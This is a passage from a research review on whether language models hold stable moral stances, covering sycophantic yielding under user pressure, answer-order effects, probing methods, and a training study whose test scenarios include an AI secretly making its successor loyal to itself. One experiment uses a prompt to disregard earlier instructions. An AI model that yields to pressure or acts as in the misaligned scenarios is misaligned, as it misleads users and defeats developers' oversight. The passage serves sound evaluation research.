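Planting the verdict starts every checkpoint from the same verdict, even if it would have given a different one. The prompts use plain speaker labels that a base model can follow, and the results average over both orders of the verdict words.

The remark about this evening is the control, since it gives no reason to change the verdict. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the mean chance of abandoning the planted verdict after this neutral line was still 0.46. The formula shows what that number measures:

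flip = ½[1 − P(wrong after planted "wrong")] + ½P(wrong after planted "acceptable")

A flip of 0.46 means the earlier reply had little effect, since planting "wrong" instead of "acceptable" raised the probability of "wrong" as the second reply by only 0.08.

Flip measures how closely a model sticks to a reply already in the text, which is one kind of consistency among several. A model that guessed would have a flip of 0.50, as would one that ignored the planted reply and gave its own firm verdict every time, so a flip of 0.50 isn't necessarily a sign of moral indecision.

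The flip then improved, falling to 0.22 within the first 4,000 steps of mid-training, before any post-training. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining in which OLMo 3's text includes instructions.

### How much models yield

Huang and Cai measure yielding by subtracting the flip after the neutral line from the flip after an opinion that opposes the planted verdict. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training.

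About two fifths of that jump in "yielding" is an improvement, because it came from the model keeping its planted verdicts better after the neutral line. The flip after that line must have fallen from 0.46 to about 0.32, while the flip under the opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91.

The timing differed in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at the first checkpoint tested, while the first version of Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, when the difference rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Between base model and release, yielding rose in some models and fell in others, and the median size of the change was 0.11. Of the two assistants built on the OLMo 3 7B base model, Instruct yielded less than the base and Think yielded more. Instruct answers directly, while Think normally reasons first, though the researchers tested it without that step.

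In most of these lineages, models were as sycophantic on average before training that rewards agreement as they were after it, although people often blame sycophancy on that training. The findings about average sycophancy in assistants therefore extend to base models.

### Which questions they yield on

Two models with the same average may change their answers under pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore build an item map, which records how much pressure changes the log-odds for each account. For the cookie story, an opposing opinion raised the average flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant, built on the same base model. Calculated directly from these averages, the increases are about 4.7 and 0.4 in log-odds.

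To find out when the released model's map takes shape, they test how well each earlier checkpoint predicts it. A simple correlation between maps would be misleading, because two models can share accounts on which their verdicts flip even without pressure. The measure removes this overlap:

1. For each account, collect the earlier checkpoint's second verdicts without pressure, both after the neutral line and with no added line. With two planted verdicts and two answer orders, this makes eight probabilities. Their log-odds make eight more predictors.
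2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the released model's map from these 16 numbers. Fit it on four fifths of the accounts, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every account has been in the test group.
3. Repeat the procedure with the earlier checkpoint's own map as an extra predictor.

If E₁ is the total squared error without the map and E₂ the error with it, then

I = 1 − E₂ / E₁

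If the map cuts the error from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map predicts no better than the unpressured answers alone. The table gives I for six released models. A sibling is another assistant trained from the same base model. Preference optimisation is the stage in which a model is trained to favour the better of two replies.

| Released model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Best sibling |
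|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The base models' maps barely predict the final result, while the checkpoints after preference optimisation come close to it. The siblings also predict it poorly, even though each OLMo 3 Instruct model started from its Think sibling's fine-tuned checkpoint. The pattern was the same on a set of 240 factual claims.

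Pretraining also doesn't gradually reveal a map that was already hidden in the base model's first answers. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints usually shared little of their maps, much like the checkpoints in Wen and colleagues' study that switched between general and shallow answers. For the base models that had a linear readout of their internal states, adding it improved the predictions by only 0.07 to 0.18.

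Still, I leaves out whatever the unpressured answers predict. On three routes that Huang and Cai examined in detail, unpressured answers from before pretraining had finished sometimes explained 30–45% of the variation in the released model's map on their own. The models' verdicts could also stay similar from the base model onwards. A base model's unpressured answers are therefore a partial guide to the assistant trained from it, though its reactions to pressure are a poor guide.

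Five experimental versions of OLMo 3 7B were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and without supervised fine-tuning. The base model's map removed 33–94% of the remaining error in predicting their maps, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning causes much of the change in the map. But the range dropped to 5–76% when the prompts used the models' official chat format, so it is less certain that these models inherit the base model's map.

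A test without pressure also can't identify the accounts most sensitive to pressure. In both sizes of Tülu 3, the 20% of accounts that flipped most often after the neutral line included none of the 20% most sensitive to an opposing opinion. Picking the same number at random would have found about 20% of them. Accounts that already flip often have little room to flip more.

### Steady across wordings, unsteady across orders

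Huang and Cai also compared the two printed orders of "wrong" and "acceptable". The average difference was close to zero in most models, but differences in opposite directions cancel out, so the spread across accounts is more informative. After the neutral line, the difference in the probability of "wrong" between the two orders had a standard deviation of about 0.10 in a typical released model and 0.56 in OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Swapping the two words must have changed OLMo's probability by more than 0.5 for many accounts.

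OLMo 3 7B Think comes from the same base model, and its standard deviation was only 0.14. During Instruct's training, the standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.50 at preference optimisation, so post-training made this inconsistency worse. Part of this was due to the plain speaker labels, since Instruct's standard deviation was 0.26 in the official chat format. Using one plain format for both the base model and the assistant gives a fair comparison of prompts, but may exaggerate how unsteady the assistant is in normal use.

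In the first version of Apertus 8B, strong order dependence began during pretraining and remained in the released model. The appendix tests whether its item map depends on order or wording by computing the map twice, from separate halves of the data, and correlating the results. The two wordings state the user's opinion directly ("wrong") or by negation ("not acceptable"). If the correlation is r, the reliability is 2r / (1 + r), which corrects for using only half the data each time.

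Apertus scored 0.98 across wordings and 0.09 across orders. Its pattern of yielding was almost perfectly repeatable when the user's opinion was reworded, but nearly unrelated from one printed order to the other. A test that only reworded the opinion would have missed the effect of order. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 0.70 across wordings and 0.71 across orders, so its pattern of yielding was fairly repeatable, even though its verdicts without pressure depended heavily on order.

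### Opinions attached to option numbers

A training experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how this combination can arise. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered on opposite sides of the scale. Then they trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%.

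Before this training, the base models chose the first option on 95–100% of the questions, so the researchers did not treat those answers as values. Training seemed to solve the problem, as the models then gave different answers to different questions. On topics from the training text, they favoured the majority group even more than the text did.

The researchers next reversed the order of the answer texts but kept the numbers in ascending order. In most cases, this reversed the measured effect of the training text, so models trained on a larger share of Democratic answers gave fewer of them.

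If the training answer to a question is "Strongly agree", printed as option 1 of 4, a model may learn to answer 1 instead of learning the opinion. In the reversed prompt, option 1 is "Strongly disagree", so a model that learned the number endorses the opposite position. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, particularly after the later training stages. Asking which statement is closer to the model's own view, or adding that there is no right answer, changed the results much less.

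The fine-tuning therefore replaced one order problem with another. The base models picked 1 for nearly every question, while the trained models picked the number that went with the question. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the three models had a similar weakness. Their answers under the reversed format differed from those under the other formats on 47–51% of questions. No other format produced as much disagreement, although letters came close for one model.

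Training history also affected how easily a prompt could change the model's opinions. When supervised fine-tuning had left Llama neutral between Democratic and Republican answers, a prompt to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer flipped 33% of the relevant answers. When supervised fine-tuning had produced a clear preference and later stages kept it, the prompt flipped 7%. Two models with the same final score can therefore differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, although some of the resistance may come from a tendency to stick to a particular number.

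Post-training may steady a model only against the kinds of changes that its examples contain, which would explain why it makes some judgments steadier and others less steady. Liu and colleagues trained on 25 rewordings of each question but didn't vary the answer options, and their models' answers held up much better under new framings than under a new order. Chatbot training may have a similar gap if the people who rate replies rarely see a question beside its opposite. Maier, in comments that Dolan quotes, argues that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases and that developers need systematic tests for inconsistent answers. If the explanation is right, repeating the opinion training with the options shuffled should remove most of the reversal.

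## Does inconsistency show that there is no stance to measure?

Suppose a base model endorses a moral position under half of the ways of asking about it and rejects it under the other half. There are three main explanations:

- **No stance:** the model has no leaning on the question, and the form of the question produces the answer.
- **Noisy instrument:** the model has a leaning, but each way of asking adds its own error.
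- **Many writers:** the model imitates the many people who wrote its training text, and the wording changes which of them it expects to be writing.

A single reversed answer fits all three, but they imply different results when a researcher averages over many forms of a question or states in the prompt who is answering.

| Explanation | Average over many balanced forms | Changes of wording that matter | Naming the writer in the prompt |
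|---|---|---|---|
| No stance | About the same for every question | Any, even ones that carry no information | The form still decides the answer |
| Noisy instrument | Differs between questions, and a new set of forms gives similar values | Any, in no particular pattern | The errors stay about as large |
| Many writers | Depends on which writers the chosen forms suggest | Those that hint at the writer's views | Different forms agree much more |

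### When the form supplies the answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* is the best-known case for the no-stance explanation, although its conclusion is milder than its title suggests. It tested up to ten chat-tuned models on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, every model often failed to choose one, and four never chose. The paper argues that if a model takes a side only when forced, that choice is weak evidence about the model.

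Base models rarely refuse to answer, but rescaling a low answer share forces a choice in much the same way.

Two of the models also answered every proposition under ten nearly identical opening questions, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. A model that chose sides by coin flip would contradict itself on almost all 62, since ten flips match only 0.2% of the time. Answers to such similar prompts aren't independent like coin flips, so this comparison makes the models look more consistent than it should. Even so, the 48 and 39 propositions on which they never contradicted themselves are hard to explain as pure chance.

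However, they could come from a habit of agreeing. When the prompts asked for a short text instead of an option, Mistral's majority position changed from agreement to disagreement on 23 propositions and GPT-3.5's on 19. Neither model's majority position changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-way change suggests that at least one of the two formats biases the answers.

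The paper places these models between having one stable persona and having an unlimited number. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political compass under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites Rozado's finding that models' political biases keep their direction across different questionnaires. If the answers depended only on the form of the question, they wouldn't keep that direction unless the questionnaires all biased answers the same way.

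Neither result is specific to base models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged base models' survey answers over option orders, the answers were nearly uniform. This fits the no-stance explanation better than any result from the Political Compass experiments.

### A leaning behind noisy answers

If the instrument is noisy, a researcher can ask in several ways and average the results, as psychologists do with questionnaires. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between questions:

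R = V(item) / (V(item) + V(form) / k)

V(item) is the variance of the model's underlying leanings across questions, V(form) is the variance added by the form of the question, and k is the number of forms averaged.

Suppose the item variance is 0.04 and the form variance is 0.12. With one form, R = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25, so three quarters of the variation in scores comes from the form. Averaging over eight independent forms reduces the form variance to 0.015 and raises R to 0.04 / 0.055 = 0.73. Reaching 0.90 would take 27 forms. A model can therefore reverse its answers often and still have measurable leanings.

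The prompts' errors are not independent if "yes" supports the position in all eight, because the prompts then share any pull towards "yes". A pull that adds 0.20 to every score makes the mean 0.20 too high, however many prompts the researcher uses. Reliability wouldn't reveal the problem, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between questions unchanged. The researcher could detect it only by including prompts in which "no" supports the position.

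A shared error that varies between questions is more misleading. Suppose half of the form variance, 0.06, comes from a preference for formal-sounding options, which all eight prompts share. Averaging reduces only the other half, to 0.0075, so the total variance of the means is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.0075 = 0.1075. A second set of prompts with the same flaw would reproduce 93% of this variance, although only 37% of it comes from the model's leanings. The scores would therefore have high reliability (repeatability) but low validity, because they mostly measure the preference for formal-sounding options.

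If the answers are a noisy reading of something stable, the information inside the model should also be steadier than the answers. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using sixteen base and chat-tuned models. They recorded which true statements the models classed as true in their answers, and which ones a set of probes classed as true. They then introduced invented claims such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They retrained the probes with these claims labelled as true, and tested the models' answers again with 100 of the claims in the prompt before the question.

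Among true statements about cities, 36.3% lost their "true" verdict in the answers, compared with 2.1% in the probes. For word definitions, the rate was higher in the probes (32.7%) than in the answers (21.4%).

These percentages include statements that were never judged true in the first place. Of the city statements that were first judged true, 59% lost that verdict when judged by the model's answers and 2% when judged by the probes. For word definitions, the figures were 53% and 47%. The probes were therefore steadier on both subjects, but only slightly on definitions. The idea that the answers are a noisy readout of stable knowledge fits the city results much better than the definition results. The comparison is rough, because the probes were tested by retraining a classifier and the answers by adding 100 sentences to the prompt, and because the totals combine base and chat-tuned models.

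### Many writers

A base model learns from text by people who disagree with one another. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* draws on Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds and on Janus's essay *Simulators* to describe a pretrained model as more like a role-player with many possible characters than a single person. On this view, each prompt contains clues about which character is speaking.

Suppose the question is whether assisted dying is morally wrong. In the training text, opponents of assisted dying answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and supporters with probability 0.1. If the wording suggests an opponent with probability w, the model's probability of "yes" is

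P(yes) = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

If the wording suggests an opponent with weight w = 0.7, the probability of "yes" is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. If a different wording lowers w to 0.4, the probability falls to 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The model's answer changes from "yes" to "no" even though no writer's view has changed.

The same mechanism can break the negation rule. Asked whether assisted dying is *not* morally wrong, opponents answer "yes" with probability 0.1 and supporters with probability 0.9, so both groups are coherent. But if the negated wording lowers the probability that the writer is an opponent from 0.7 to 0.4, the model's probability of "yes" is 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. With 0.66 for the original question, the sum is 1.24. A flip pair would give a stance z of 0.08 and a pull b of 0.24. This pull comes from the change in the expected writer, (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.1), but a researcher could easily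 mistake it for a preference for the word "yes".

Averaging helps less here than it does with random error. Two researchers could each average over fifty sensible wordings and get different results, because their wordings suggest different mixtures of writers. It would be better to state in the prompt who is answering. If both wordings make it almost certain that the writer is an opponent, the model should endorse "it is wrong" with a probability of about 0.9 each time.

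The evidence that this works in base models is mixed. Haller and colleagues' prompts described each politician well enough for the tuned Llama to predict most answers, but the large base model's probabilities varied little between politicians. The base model either didn't infer the writer's views or didn't apply them to the answer.

The many-writers account also implies that a stance belongs to a character the prompt suggests, so a claim about the stance has to specify the character.

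### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A model can also be perfectly consistent without judging the question. Attempts to use consistency to find what a model knows show this most clearly.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe on a model's activations without being given any correct answers:

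1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes".
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Have the probe turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these p+ for the "Yes" version and p− for the "No" version.
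4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions.

L = [p+ − (1 − p−)]² + [min(p+, p−)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. If it were the only term, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have zero loss, just as the evenly split model passed the negation sum. The second term penalises this indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. A probability of 0.9 for both answers gives 1.45.

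The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained on correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. For GPT-J, a base model, the probe scored 61.7% and the model's own answers, with the same correction, scored 56.0%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probes using whichever assignment was more accurate.

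In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize this loss without detecting knowledge. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p+ = 1 and p− = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe's output doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

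The proof shows that such probes can exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to chance, while many probes identified the random word perfectly. In another, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The review's sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominent.

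The consistency requirement also contributed little. A standard technique that finds the direction in which activations vary most made similar predictions without requiring consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying problem, which is that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge after the method removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" endings.

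The same objection applies to a model's answers. A base model could answer every form of the peanut cookie question consistently by checking only whether the story mentions an allergy. A control story in which the narrator leaves out the nuts because of the allergy would expose this. The possibility that the model is tracking what most people would say is harder to rule out, because in each story that would give the same verdict as a judgment of its own. A system trained to predict what people write may have no judgment beyond that prediction.

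### What would make it a belief?

Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief, all of them matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, most of the represented beliefs are true.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs roughly obey the rules of logic or probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
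- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output, so altering it changes the output in the way a change of belief should.

They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. An economist can ask someone to bet on a claim, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may have no interest in them.

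No single criterion is enough. Probes that another team trained for accuracy scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40–60% once the test included negated sentences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported this among other failures, and also tested the method of Burns and colleagues. Coherence alone is too weak because properties such as "most Westerners believe this sentence" can satisfy it about as well as truth does.

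By these criteria, some of the base models Laubrock tested did poorly on negated facts. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe fitted on statements about cities without negation ranked false negated statements above true ones, which counts against both coherence and uniformity.

Contested moral questions are harder still, because they have no agreed answers to check accuracy against. Herrmann and Levinstein propose showing that a method works on settled questions before extending it to others. For morals, this could mean starting with cases on which nearly everyone agrees, though a method that works on those might still be detecting popular opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require beliefs to stay the same while training changes the model's weights, so a reversal between two checkpoints doesn't show that either one lacked a belief.

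### Decisive but pliable

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a training experiment in which a model's verdicts became more consistent but its moral judgment did not improve. The researchers gave a small instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments the model judged better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also improve its judgment. Consistency increased even though the training did not reward it directly.

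| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model reversed its verdict less than half as often when the options swapped places. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before training, accepted the user's premises more often and understood fables slightly less well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may adopt the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest one available.

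The improvement in consistency also did not extend to comparing pairs of arguments written by people. The same model's preference depended on the order of the arguments in 29.9% of cases before training and 38.5% after.

Four solved examples in the prompt stabilised the original model more than training did. With examples chosen for the task, only 2.1% of verdicts changed with the order, and arbitrary examples lowered the rate to 4.3%. However, the chosen examples also made the model accept the user's framing in 29% of cases. Researchers often put solved examples in prompts for base models, so a stable answer may be partly due to the examples.

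The experiment used one small model that reasoned before answering, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The same split between consistency and judgment appeared in all three versions, but none of them started from a base model.

### A leaning that training text can move

The best evidence that a base model can have a measurable leaning comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied the training text and measured how the answers changed. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices acted badly (for one version) or well (for the other).

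Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 scenarios from texts about AI safety. Each has one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The prompt addresses the model as an AI, lists the two actions as A and B, and ends where the answer letter would go. Each scenario appears in four layouts and both option orders, so it has eight prompts.

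The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over the eight prompts. In the last two rows, the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
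| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Misaligned AI, at the end only | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned AI, at the end only | 1% | 1% |

A preference for one answer letter can't explain the 9% misaligned rate. If a model answers a scenario by letter alone, it chooses the misaligned action in exactly half of the prompts, because each scenario is asked with the options in both orders. So the model with the 9% rate could have answered at most 18% of the scenarios this way. For the model trained on ordinary text, the same calculation gives a maximum of 90%, so its 45% misaligned rate may reflect hardly any leaning toward either action.

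The layouts can't explain the difference between the two models either. The published standard errors imply that the ordinary model's rate had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across the eight prompts, while the two models' rates differed by 36 points.

The leaning also extended to scenarios without matching documents and persisted through later training. After all the models had the same post-training and were prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents about aligned AI. The effect was fairly narrow, since the base models barely differed on a Big Five personality test. Fiction about admirable AI characters had much less effect than documents about high-stakes choices.

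These results fit the many-writers account, and here the prompt names the character. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how the model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave. Their documents changed that prediction, but the model might not favour the same actions when continuing a story by someone else.

The same average can also come from consistent or inconsistent answers. A rate of 9% could mean that the model chose the misaligned action in all eight prompts for 9% of the scenarios, which would make its answers perfectly consistent. It could also mean that the model chose it in just one of the eight prompts for about 72% of the scenarios, so that most scenarios had at least one reversal.

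The prompts also never reworded the scenarios or actions, and never asked a negated question, such as which action the AI should *not* take. A model that had only learned to pick the more virtuous-sounding text would do well on the existing test but fail on negated questions. The scenarios without matching documents don't rule this out, because the same model wrote them in the same style.

These base models are also unusual because their midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which Tice and colleagues added to familiarise them with the format. All the versions had this training, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but an ordinary base model with the same leaning might not express it as clearly. Training was also too expensive to repeat with different random starts. A difference of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but the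 increase from 45% to 51% could be.

### Checks for a claim about a stance

A researcher who claims that a base model has a stance should be able to show that the model passes these checks. The last column applies them to the model that Tice and colleagues trained with documents about aligned AI throughout training.

| Check | What would count as failing | Result for the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
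| Distance from an even split | z is close to zero after averaging | Pass |
| Option order and layout | The favoured position depends on the letter or layout | Pass on average |
| Negation | The model gives the same answer to a question and its negation | No test |
| New wordings | The leaning disappears when someone else rewrites the question | No test of the same scenarios in new words |
| Agreement on each question | Reversals on single questions cancel out in the average | Unclear from the averages |
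| Lookalike features | The model gives the same answer when the morally relevant facts change | Partial, through new scenarios |
| Named speaker | The leaning changes under equivalent descriptions of the same speaker | One description, as an AI |
| Nearby checkpoints | The leaning reverses shortly before or after | Final rates typically reached early in midtraining |

The negation check also needs a factual control question in the same format. It also helps to check whether different kinds of output agree. Huang compared assistants' averaged stances with their written decisions, and a base model's averaged stances could similarly be compared with how it continues a story.

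Even when a model passes every check, its answers support only a limited claim. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* recommends local claims over global ones, and the results for the aligned model support a local claim. When a prompt addresses this model as an AI and offers two actions, the model usually favours the aligned action, whichever letter labels it.
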